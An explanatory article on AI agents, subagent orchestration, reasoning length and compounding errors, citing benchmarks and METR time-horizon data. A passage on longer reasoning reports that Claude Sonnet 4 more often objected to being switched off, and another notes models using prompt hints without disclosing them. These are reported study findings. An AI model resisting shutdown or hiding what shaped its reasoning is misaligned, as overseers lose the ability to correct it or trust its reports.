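# How multi-step reasoning and subagents change what AI agents produce

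## What separates a single completion, a reasoning loop and a team of subagents?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. There are three common ways to use one. It can answer a request in one go. It can run in a loop, writing out some reasoning, using a tool such as a web search, reading the output and continuing until it has a result; a model running this way is an AI agent. Or an agent can divide the job among further agents, called subagents, and combine their results. Coding and research assistants now offer all three, often through the same text box. The results can differ even when the model and the request are the same.

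### From tokens to agents

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For any text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampler draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and the model runs again on the slightly longer text. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the likeliest token. If the model gives token $i$ a raw score $z_i$, then at temperature $T$ the sampler draws it with probability

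$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

If two candidate tokens have probabilities of 80% and 20% at $T = 1$, the split is about 94 to 6 at $T = 0.5$ and about 67 to 33 at $T = 2$. As $T$ approaches zero, the likelier token's probability approaches 100%. Each later draw depends on the tokens already drawn, so one unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the text.

A completion is the text a model produces from one input in one call. The context is everything the model can read when it produces its next output: instructions, the request, any documents the user pasted in, and whatever the model has written so far. Written reasoning can therefore affect the answer if it comes first, because it is in the context when the model writes the answer. A single completion can include pages of reasoning, but it can't include new information from outside, because nothing enters the context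 during the call except the model's own tokens.

The loop lifts that restriction. A tool is a function, such as a search or a calculator, that the model can request by writing the request in a fixed format. The harness, meaning the software around the model that supplies tools, manages the context and starts subagents, executes the request and adds the output to the context for the next call. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a comparison of agent designs by researchers at Google and MIT, write the cycle roughly like this:

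$$a_t = \pi(h_t), \qquad o_t = E(a_t), \qquad h_{t+1} = h_t \oplus (a_t, o_t)$$

The history $h_0$ contains only the task. At each step, the model's policy $\pi$ picks an action $a_t$, the environment $E$ returns an observation $o_t$, and the harness appends both to the history. Nothing is removed until the history outgrows the context window (the most text the model can take in at once), and then some of it must be. Kim and colleagues still count an agent that criticises and redoes its own work as a single agent, since all the reasoning happens in one sequence with one history. A run is one complete execution of a task, from request to final result.

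A subagent has its own history, which is usually nearly empty. The orchestrator is the agent that divides the task, instructs the subagents and combines their results. According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent Claude Code, as of November 2026, an ordinary subagent starts with its own standing instructions, a message from the orchestrator describing the task and, in most cases, the project's instruction files and a snapshot of the state of the code repository. It does not receive the conversation so far or the files that the orchestrator has already opened. Its searches and the contents of the files it reads stay in its own context, and it returns only a summary. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the orchestrator's whole conversation.

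### One task in three forms

As an example, a user asks a model to compare last year's accounts of companies A, B and C and name the one with the highest operating margin (operating profit divided by revenue). The request takes up 500 tokens, a page of search results 1,000, one company's accounts 10,000 and a subagent's report 500. These figures are invented to make the counting easy, and they ignore the short messages that the model writes along the way.

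A single completion is one call to the model. If the user pastes in all three sets of accounts, the model reads 30,500 tokens and has everything it needs. If the user pastes in nothing, the model has only the request and what it learned in training, which may be a year out of date or wrong. Kim and colleagues call a task agentic when interaction with an environment accounts for more than a set share of the best achievable score. By that test, comparing the accounts is an ordinary reading task if the user pastes them in and an agentic task if not.

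An agent working alone needs seven calls to cover the three companies. It uses one call per company to request a search, another to open the accounts, and a final call to write the answer. Each call's input includes the whole history so far. The first call's input is only the original request, but by the third, when the agent starts looking for company B, the input also includes company A's accounts. By the seventh, it includes every search result and all three sets of accounts, for a total of 33,500 tokens. Across all seven calls, the input adds up to 105,500 tokens.

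A team makes eleven calls. In the first, the orchestrator reads the request and writes three assignments. Each subagent then makes three calls (search, open, report), the last of which has 11,500 tokens of input, all about one company. The orchestrator's final call takes in the request and the three reports, about 2,000 tokens, but not the accounts. Because the subagents work at the same time, the longest chain of calls that must run in sequence is five, compared with seven for the lone agent.

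Suppose company B states its operating profit before a restructuring charge, and mentions this only in a footnote. The single completion (with pasted accounts) and the lone agent's last call both have the footnote in context. The orchestrator has it only if B's subagent included it in the report, and nothing in that subagent's context showed that A and C deduct such charges. The orchestrator can go back for more, but only if something in the reports prompts it to. Claude Code can resume a finished subagent with its history intact, and the lead agent in Anthropic's research product can start extra subagents when it judges the findings insufficient.

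The team reads 43,000 tokens in all, less than half the lone agent's total. Real teams use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent on equivalent tasks, according to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, which attributes the excess to duplicated context, coordination messages and the summaries written for each handoff. Real subagents also do much more than one search and one download. According to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), its engineers told the orchestrator that a direct comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 tool calls each. Three such subagents would make 30 to 45 tool calls on a job that the lone agent above did in six.

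The three-company job is close to the uses vendors intend. In an example from OpenAI's developer documentation, the company's GPT-6 Astra model gives two software releases to separate subagents. Each subagent works only from its own release notes. The orchestrator waits for both before combining their results, and is instructed not to invent missing details.

### Five arrangements

A team can be organized in several ways, depending on which agents may send text to which others. Kim and colleagues compare four of these with a single agent. In the table, $n$ is the number of agents, $k$ the maximum number of steps each takes, $r$ the number of rounds the orchestrator runs, $d$ the number of debate rounds and $p$ the number of rounds of messages between peers. The call counts show how the work grows and are not exact totals.

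| Arrangement | Who exchanges text | Where the final result comes from | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | One agent with one history | $k$ |
| Independent agents | Each agent reports to a collector | The collector joins the outputs | $nk + 1$ |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator and each subagent | The orchestrator checks and combines | $rnk + r$ |
| Peer-to-peer | Every agent with every other | Consensus after debate | $dnk + 1$ |
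| Hybrid | As with an orchestrator, plus some messages between peers | The orchestrator combines | $rnk + r + p$ |

In the independent version, the collector joins the agents' outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. For the three accounts, it would print three margins and leave the reader to compare them. Kim and colleagues designed it this way to separate the effect of working in parallel from any effect of error correction. Many other systems also run agents separately but then take a majority vote, so results for this version do not carry over to them.

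Peer-to-peer agents could resolve the restructuring charge themselves, since B's agent would see how the other two had calculated their margins. But three agents taking three steps each, followed by two rounds of debate, would need about 19 calls. In the hybrid, B's agent could ask A's agent about the charge directly while the orchestrator stayed in charge of the overall task.

Products do not always fit the table. Claude Code mostly follows the orchestrator pattern, but named agents can also message one another. By default, subagents can also start their own subagents, down to three layers below the main conversation, which none of the five arrangements describes. No arrangement is best for every task, because splitting work helps some tasks and harms others. Kim and colleagues measured changes from 80.8% better than a single agent to 70.0% worse. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective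 for Coding?*, Zhang (2026) found gains of about 1 to 5 percentage points on building whole programs.

### How the three forms developed

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google put a few worked solutions into the prompt, and large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more arithmetic word problems. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), Denny Zhou and colleagues had a model break a problem into subquestions and answer them in order, using its earlier answers. *ReAct* (2022), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, alternated written reasoning with actions such as looking something up in Wikipedia, which is roughly how today's agent loop works. All three methods relied on prompting. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1, released in preview in September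 2024, to reason at length before answering, so users no longer had to ask for it. By the following summer, companies were offering products that run several copies of a model. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) names Grok 4 Heavy, in which several agents work on the same task in parallel, and Anthropic's Claude Research and Claude Code. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison described subagents as widely supported in coding agents.

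Whether the user or the agent decides to split the work varies by product and is changing. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, in June 2026 Codex started subagents only on explicit request, by default one layer deep and with at most six agent threads open at once. By September, OpenAI documented an "Ultra" setting, for eligible accounts and certain models, at which ChatGPT may delegate suitable work without being asked. At other settings, the user should still ask. Claude Code delegates unprompted when a task matches the description of an available subagent. The same request may therefore go to a single agent or a team, depending on the setting.

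### Four things that can differ

Whether a team does better than a single agent depends on what someone measures. The obvious measure is whether the final answer is correct, for example whether company A has the highest margin, as the answer claims.

Systems also differ in how much their answers vary over repeated runs. Each run samples its output anew, and Anthropic reports that its agents behave differently from run to run even with identical prompts. One system might name company A in ten runs out of ten, another in seven. An average over many tasks can hide this difference. Two systems may both be right 80% of the time, but one always fails on the same fifth of the tasks while the other fails on any given task one time in five. Repeating a run would help only with the second kind of failure.

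Two runs can reach the same answer through different actions. One might take A's margin from the filed accounts and another from a news article, and both report the same number. Anthropic's engineers point out that one agent might search three sources and another ten, and both approaches can be valid. They therefore recommend judging the outcome and whether the process was reasonable, rather than requiring prescribed steps. When tools can change things as well as read them, the actions need to be judged separately from the answer, because an agent with write access to a spreadsheet can return the correct margin and still damage the spreadsheet.

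Chats, agents and teams of subagents differ in token use and running time, which don't necessarily rise together. In Anthropic's data, agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut the time for complex research queries by up to 90% compared with Anthropic's own earlier system, which ran searches one after another. Anthropic says elsewhere that teams often take longer overall than a single agent because they do so much more computing.

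A fair comparison therefore has to give both sides the same budget of a stated resource, and the choice of resource can affect which side does better. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of steps, so each member of a team got fewer steps than an agent working alone. Zhang compared scores at equal time and at equal cost.

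## How does longer reasoning change a model's answer?

A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can do calculations that it can't do when it answers immediately. It can also reach the right answer, keep reasoning and end up with a wrong one. Both effects recur in agents, because they reason before each action.

### Why written steps add computation

A language model computes each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, however hard the question is. Each layer works on the results of the layer below, so the number of layers, or depth, limits how many operations the model can do in sequence before it produces the token.

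Writing a token gets around this limit because the next pass starts again at the bottom layer with that token as input. Later passes can also read the internal values from earlier tokens, but each layer reads only what the layer below produced. Only the written token carries information from the top layer back to the bottom. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe writing a token as resetting the depth of an intermediate result to zero in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. In this literature, a chain of thought is the sequence of steps that the model writes before its answer.

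Suppose a coin lies under the first of five cups. Someone swaps the cups in positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 5, 5 and 3, 3 and 1, 3 and 4, and finally 4 and 1. A model that writes down the coin's position after each swap produces 2, 5, 3, 1, 1, 4. Each position depends only on the previous one and a single swap. A model that answers at once has to work out the combined effect of all six swaps before it writes anything. It can do this partly in parallel, combining the swaps in pairs and then in pairs of pairs, so a deep network may be able to handle six. But longer lists need more layers, and a long enough list needs more than the network has.

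Li and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on a harder version in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without written steps, the networks mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing among five positions. With written ste, even shallow networks could learn the task. A third group learned to predict the same intermediate results but could not read them back when answering. It did worse than the group that could, so richer training data does not explain the whole gain. An older experiment by Wei and colleagues fits this explanation. They prompted a model to write a row of dots as long as the working would have been, and it did no better than when it answered directly.

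### What the theorems prove

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how much a transformer could compute with the best possible weights, depending on how many steps it writes out for an input of $n$ tokens.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a circuit of fixed depth can solve, which excludes following an arbitrary finite-state machine |
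| About $\log n$ | Slightly more at best, but still not whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links |
| About $n$ | Any finite-state machine |
| A polynomial in $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

A finite-state machine reads a list of inputs and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in, so the cups belong in the third row. The claims about what a transformer can't do depend on unproved conjectures that most complexity theorists believe. Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete reasoning problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help.

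Their general result places $\mathrm{CoT}(t(n))$, the set of problems a transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps, between two classes of ordinary computation:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, can solve in about $t(n)$ steps, and the tilde means the bound ignores logarithmic factors. On the left, one written token can imitate one step of the machine. On the right, a Turing machine can compute anything the model computes with $t$ tokens in about $t^2 + n^2$ steps. Li and colleagues similarly prove that a transformer can reproduce any circuit of $T$ logic gates by writing $T$ tokens. It computes one gate per token, looking up the gate's inputs in the original input and the tokens it has already written.

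These results concern what some setting of the weights could do. They don't show that training finds those weights, or that a trained model carries out each step correctly. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions use an idealised form of attention, in which a layer averages exactly over some earlier tokens and ignores the rest. Li and colleagues allow a different network for each input length. The impossibility results concern inputs of unlimited length, so they don't establish whether a particular model will manage six swaps, or sixty, without writing anything down. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) cites later work that calculates the minimum number of steps for particular algorithms, but these minimums don't predict how many steps a model will write.

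Longer reasoning can't work out an answer that doesn't follow from the prompt, such as a stranger's birthday. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) make this point formally in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*. When the answer is an arbitrary fact, reasoning without tools only reprocesses what the model already contains, so it can't add information about the answer. It might still help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, but whether it does has to be tested.

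### Where accuracy rises and where it levels off

A reasoning budget is the number of tokens a system may use for intermediate reasoning. Vendors usually offer it as an effort setting or a token target. With open models, researchers can enforce it by cutting off the reasoning at the limit or by appending the word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop early.

Asking for a set amount of reasoning in the prompt is a less reliable way to control its length. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens on school maths problems when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Accuracy stayed flat across the budgets. Flat accuracy can therefore mean either that extra reasoning didn't help or that the model did hardly any extra reasoning.

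The steepest recent rise comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 tests how well a system adapts to unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize, which runs the test, evaluated Astra at six effort settings in two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations.

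| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, the score more than tripled from low to maximum effort, with most of the gain coming before the extra high setting, but low effort scored much worse than no reasoning effort. In the other harness, there was almost no room for more effort to raise the score. Keeping the earlier work affected the score more than any change of effort setting did, and someone who tested only one harness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about reasoning effort in the other.

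Scores typically approach a ceiling as reasoning time increases, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. For example, ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that going from high to maximum effort raised Opus 5's score from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and left it at 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. These are ARC Prize's two older tests, which use static puzzles.

The gains from longer reasoning can also be small and end early. Zhao and colleagues tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to outside sources. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 percentage points between low and medium effort on FRAMES, a benchmark whose questions combine several facts, but gained nothing more at high effort. Two Gemini 2.5 models improved by over 6 points on SimpleQA,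 a set of short factual questions, when their budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens. Zhao and colleagues attribute this improvement to the 256-token budget cutting the reasoning off before it was complete. Doubling the 1,024-token budget brought no further gain.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Accuracy can fall when a model reasons for longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports how often answers changed as an enforced token budget grew from 500 to 16,000. At first, more answers went from wrong to right than from right to wrong. Beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model still corrected some mistakes, but it changed more answers from right to wrong. This reversal came earlier on easy problems.

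Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, looked inside individual reasoning traces. They took six open models of up to 32 billion parameters and recorded 16 traces for each question in maths, science and programming. They then cut each trace at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each. Write $L(k)$ for the number of reasoning tokens up to cut $k$, $P(k)$ for the share of correct answers there, and $k^*$ for the earliest cut with the highest share. With $n$ as the end of the trace, their two measures are

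$$\text{overthinking ratio} = 1 - \frac{L(k^*)}{L(n)}, \qquad \text{accuracy degradation} = P(k^*) - P(n)$$

On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point where accuracy was highest, and by the end accuracy had fallen by 9.03 percentage points. A larger share of tokens after that point did not necessarily mean a larger loss. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 78.8% of the tokens came after it, but accuracy fell by only 1.83 points. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell by 16.98 points.

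These losses are probably overestimated. With 16 answers per cut, an estimate of 50% has a standard error of 12.5 points. A trace of average length has about 30 cuts, and the highest of 30 noisy estimates will usually be above the true accuracy at that cut. Guan and colleagues also choose the best point in hindsight, using the correct answers, and present it as an idealised reference. The three practical stopping methods they tried did worse than this ideal. Their finding about single steps is more reliable. Most late steps changed nothing, and among those that did, losses became more common relative to gains.

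The best-known demonstration that longer reasoning can do harm is an older paper, *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025). Gema, Hägele and colleagues designed four kinds of task on which longer reasoning might do damage. The first asks a trivial counting question with distractions added. The prompt might mention an apple and an orange, include probability statements or Python code, and ask for the number of fruits, which is always two. The second gives facts about a student's habits and asks for a grade. The third consists of logic puzzles in which each clue rules out some arrangements, and the fourth consists of questionnaires about safety-related attitudes.

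The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled setup, they asked for different reasoning budgets and compared the averages. In the natural setup, they set no budget, sampled five answers per question and sorted them from shortest to longest. On counting questions with mathematical distractors, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% in both setups as reasoning grew longer. DeepSeek R1's fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors in the natural setup, but did not fall this way in the controlled one. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and its accuracy rose with length in the controlled setup when the distractor was code. On the logic puzzles, all three models did worse with longer reasoning in the natural setup, while the controlled results were mixed.

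In the natural setup, a model may reason for longer because it is confused, so confusion could explain both the length and the wrong answer. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that correct solutions are often shorter than incorrect ones to the same question, but this could be because long reasoning causes errors or because confusion causes both. In the controlled setup, the experimenters choose the budget, so confusion can't explain a difference between averages, although a prompt to think harder may change more than the length. The evidence that longer reasoning makes answers worse is therefore good for Opus 4 on the counting task but weak for R1, despite R1's much bigger drop. The experiments with enforced budgets and cut traces also support this conclusion, because the researchers decide where the reasoning stops.

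The tasks are also artificial, as Gema and colleagues acknowledge, and their models kept high accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) later used the natural setup on more ordinary benchmarks. Without misleading material in the prompt, longer answers did better on two benchmarks, one of them a test of tool-using agents in customer service, and worse on two others. With misleading material, longer answers did worse on all four. This is worrying for agents, which collect many irrelevant search results and file contents, though the same doubt about cause and effect applies.

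Gema and colleagues' traces suggest how this happens. On the counting task, a model would start with the distractors, consider the simple answer and then go back to the distractors. The longest attempts at the logic puzzles contained a lot of second-guessing. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) reports that once a trace has moved away from a correct answer, it is more likely to stay wrong than to return to it. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out a structural reason why recovery is hard. A model following a single line of reasoning has no other attempt to compare it with, so it has to repair an early misconception in the same text that contains it. Making several short attempts avoids this problem but creates others, which a later section covers.

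### Does the answer depend on the written steps?

A model might settle on its answer before it writes a page of reasoning. Researchers test for this by altering the reasoning. In the early-answering test, they cut it short and make the model answer at once. In the cups example, they might stop the model after "2, 5, 3" and ask where the coin is. If it usually says 4 anyway, it did not need to write the last three positions. In the other main test, they insert a mistake, such as changing the second position from 5 to 3, and let the model continue. A model that relies on what it has written will follow the coin from position 3 and finish at 5.

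*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* and other recent work build on a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues, which introduced early answering, a test that cuts a model's reasoning short and has it answer. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), cutting the reasoning short in 2023 often left the answer unchanged, especially in larger models. Companies had not yet trained models specifically to reason at length, so this result is weak evidence about current models.

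*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) turns the test into a score. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ of $T$ reasoning tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. The score is the average distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

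JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the model's probability of giving the answer is 95% throughout the trace, the score is zero. If the probability is 25% for the first half and 95% for the second, the score is about 0.21 bits.

For recent reasoning models, the effect of longer reasoning depends heavily on the task. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) describes a pilot experiment in which removing the last quarter of the reasoning barely reduced accuracy. Keeping only the first quarter preserved just under half of the originally correct answers.

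*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) tests eight open models on seven benchmarks, cutting the reasoning at the step where the model seemed to have committed to an answer. The remaining text was mostly padding on tasks with simple answers, but it included real work on tasks that needed more calculation. This fits the serial-computation account, in which steps matter when the model can't get the result in one pass. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), whose experiments insert errors, also links the role of the written steps to the difficulty of the task.

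Early answering can make a trace look more settled than it was if the only check is whether the answer has reached its final form, because this misses earlier changes in the answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) therefore cuts each trace after every sentence and separates three stages: no confident guess yet, a confident guess that later changes, and a confident guess that matches the final answer. The analysis covers only traces in which the reasoning improved the answer, so it can't show how often reasoning was needed.

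Inserting a mistake into a model's reasoning gives results that are harder to interpret than cutting part of it. If the final answer doesn't change, the model may not have used the written steps, or it may have used them and corrected the error. The mistake also has to look natural. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a second model writes a plausible but wrong next step in the same style as the earlier steps.

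A high score on these tests doesn't necessarily mean good reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) examines what happens when developers reward a model in training for scoring well on them. Rewarding sensitivity to cuts encouraged less informative reasoning, because an answer closer to a guess changes more easily. Models rewarded for sensitivity to mistakes explored less and corrected themselves less.

*Thought Anchors* (2025) finds that some sentences in a reasoning trace affect the rest of the trace and the answer much more than others, though its method works poorly when any one of several sentences would have been enough. An answer can also depend on the written steps even when those steps don't fully explain it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* cites earlier work in which reasoning models used a hint in the prompt but mentioned doing so less than 20% of the time.

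### Answers that are different but not better

Longer reasoning can change a model's answers a good deal even when accuracy stays flat. In most of their tests, Zhao and colleagues prompted models to answer only when sure and otherwise say they didn't know. As its reasoning grew more than eightfold, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, gave wrong answers to an additional 25% of the SimpleQA questions. In 95% of the new errors, it had declined to answer at lower effort. Its accuracy showed no consistent trend, so a benchmark that counted only correct answers would not have shown most of this change. Grok-3 mini made fewer errors with more reasoning, but 93.1% of the errors it avoided became refusals to answer, and the rest became correct answers.

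A model's confidence can also grow as it reasons. In one trace, gpt-oss-20b went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", inventing supporting details along the way, and the date was wrong. Zhao and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They also report that the eventual wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through SimpleQA traces at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The high-effort traces were over eight times longer, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in actual tokens. The model also wrote much more after that point, more than four fifths of its reasoning at high effort.

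Longer reasoning can also change how a model interprets the request. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are, which is one. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on these questions as they reasoned longer. In their reasoning traces, they often began by naming the famous puzzle and then applied its solution. Adding distractors tended to help, especially for o3, apparently because they made the puzzle harder to recognise.

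In the grade-prediction task, Opus 4's predictions followed study hours fairly closely without extended reasoning. With more reasoning, they followed sleep and stress more, even though study hours had the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. A few worked examples in the prompt largely fixed this.

Longer reasoning can also change the attitudes a model expresses. On a questionnaire from Gema and colleagues about whether the model objects to being switched off, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the answer indicating acceptance 60% of the time with little reasoning and 47% with a lot. A test at a single reasoning length would have missed this drop. With more reasoning, o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and R1 barely changed. In its longer answers, Sonnet 4 often expressed doubt about whether the preference was real or only simulated. Trends on most of the other safety questionnaires were flat or noisy,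 so this result is limited to one model and one set of questions.

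## How do errors accumulate over the steps of one run?

An agent calls its model many times in one run, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Longer tasks have more steps where this can happen. How fast the success rate falls as tasks get longer depends on whether mistakes are independent and whether the agent can correct them.

### The simplest model

Suppose a run has $L$ steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds with probability $p$ whatever happened before. The first two steps both succeed with probability $p \times p$, and the whole run succeeds with probability

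$$P(\text{success}) = p^L$$

An agent with $p = 0.99$ succeeds on 37% of 100-step runs, while one with $p = 0.999$ succeeds on 90%. A test of 50 single steps would hardly distinguish the two, since each would more likely than not make no mistakes.

Solving for the length at which half of all runs succeed gives

$$L_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p} \approx \frac{0.69}{1-p}$$

or 69 steps for the first agent and 693 for the second. Making a tenth as many errors per step lets an agent handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. High reliability is expensive, though: 99% success over 100 steps allows only about one error in 10,000 steps.

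The formula rests on four assumptions: every step is necessary, all steps are equally hard, no step affects another's chance of success, and mistakes can't be undone. Real runs violate all four to some degree, so the formula is most useful as a baseline.

### A half-life for agents

Steps are an awkward unit, because one agent may do with a single command what another does with five. The philosopher Toby Ord instead measured tasks by how long they take a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. The chance of completing a task of length $t$ is then

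$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $\lambda$ is the hazard rate and $h$ is the agent's half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. This is the $p^L$ model with very small steps. Doubling a task's length squares the probability of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's. It makes no difference whether someone describes an hour's work as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

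Ord tested the idea on data from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) ran agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimated each model's time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. Task length here means how long the task takes a human, not how long the agent works.

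Under a constant hazard rate, the ratio of the two horizons is the same for every agent:

$$\frac{T_{80}}{T_{50}} = \frac{\ln 0.8}{\ln 0.5} \approx 0.32$$

The 90% horizon would be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. METR's figures for two models allow a direct check on the first ratio. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from a METR research note (2026) on how modelling choices affect its results.

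| Model and task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | any | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original suite | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, original suite | 289 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, newer suite | about 12 hours | a little over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

Ord considered 0.25 close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data. The ratio for Opus 4.5 is much harder to reconcile with that prediction. An agent with a half-life of 289 minutes should fail about 6% of 27-minute tasks, but METR's fitted curve gives a failure rate of 20%.

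Newer models have not provided a better test. As of early September 2026, the latest addition to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR added it in May and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

### Why the two horizons are so far apart

METR doesn't observe either horizon directly. It fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads both horizons off it:

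$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}, \qquad T_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls with task length. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but agents occasionally fail them. These failures make the fitted curve shallower everywhere, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

METR demonstrated this by editing the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon, which is the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the results were strictly better. The edit also raised the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon from about 0.1 to over 0.2, so failures on tasks under 15 minutes account for much of the gap. Those failures are still a problem for Ord's model, because an agent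 with a 12-hour half-life should fail a five-minute task only about once in 200 attempts.

Errors in the task lengths have a similar effect. If METR underestimates the length of some tasks and overestimates others, agents will seem to fail at short tasks and succeed at long ones. METR estimates that 80% of human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Where no human time is available, researchers estimate the length, and 80% of their estimates fall within a factor of four. Correcting for this noise might lower the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30% and raise their 80% horizons by about 20%. For Opus 4.5, these adjustments would bring the ratio to 0.16. Both are rough guesses, and METR could not rule out that the correction would have no effect.

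In a note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) estimated that the horizons are usually uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, and by more for Opus 4.5. The newer suite, which METR (2026) released in January, narrows the error bars somewhat with 228 tasks, 31 of which take a human at least eight hours, up from 14 in the original suite.

Part of the gap could also come from differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, as Ord noted in a footnote to his first paper. Suppose half of the tasks at each length are hard and half are easy, and an agent has a half-life of 30 minutes on the hard ones and 20 hours on the easy ones. On 21-minute tasks, it succeeds at 62% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, for an average of 80%. On 118-minute tasks, it succeeds at 7% and 93%, for an average of 50%. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.18, although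 the hazard rate is constant within every task. The average falls slowly on long tasks because nearly all the successes come from the easy ones.

METR's repeated runs show that difficulty does vary this much. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeds on about a third, always fails on about a third and has mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. If it had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, six runs of the same task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time.

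### Does the risk change during a task?

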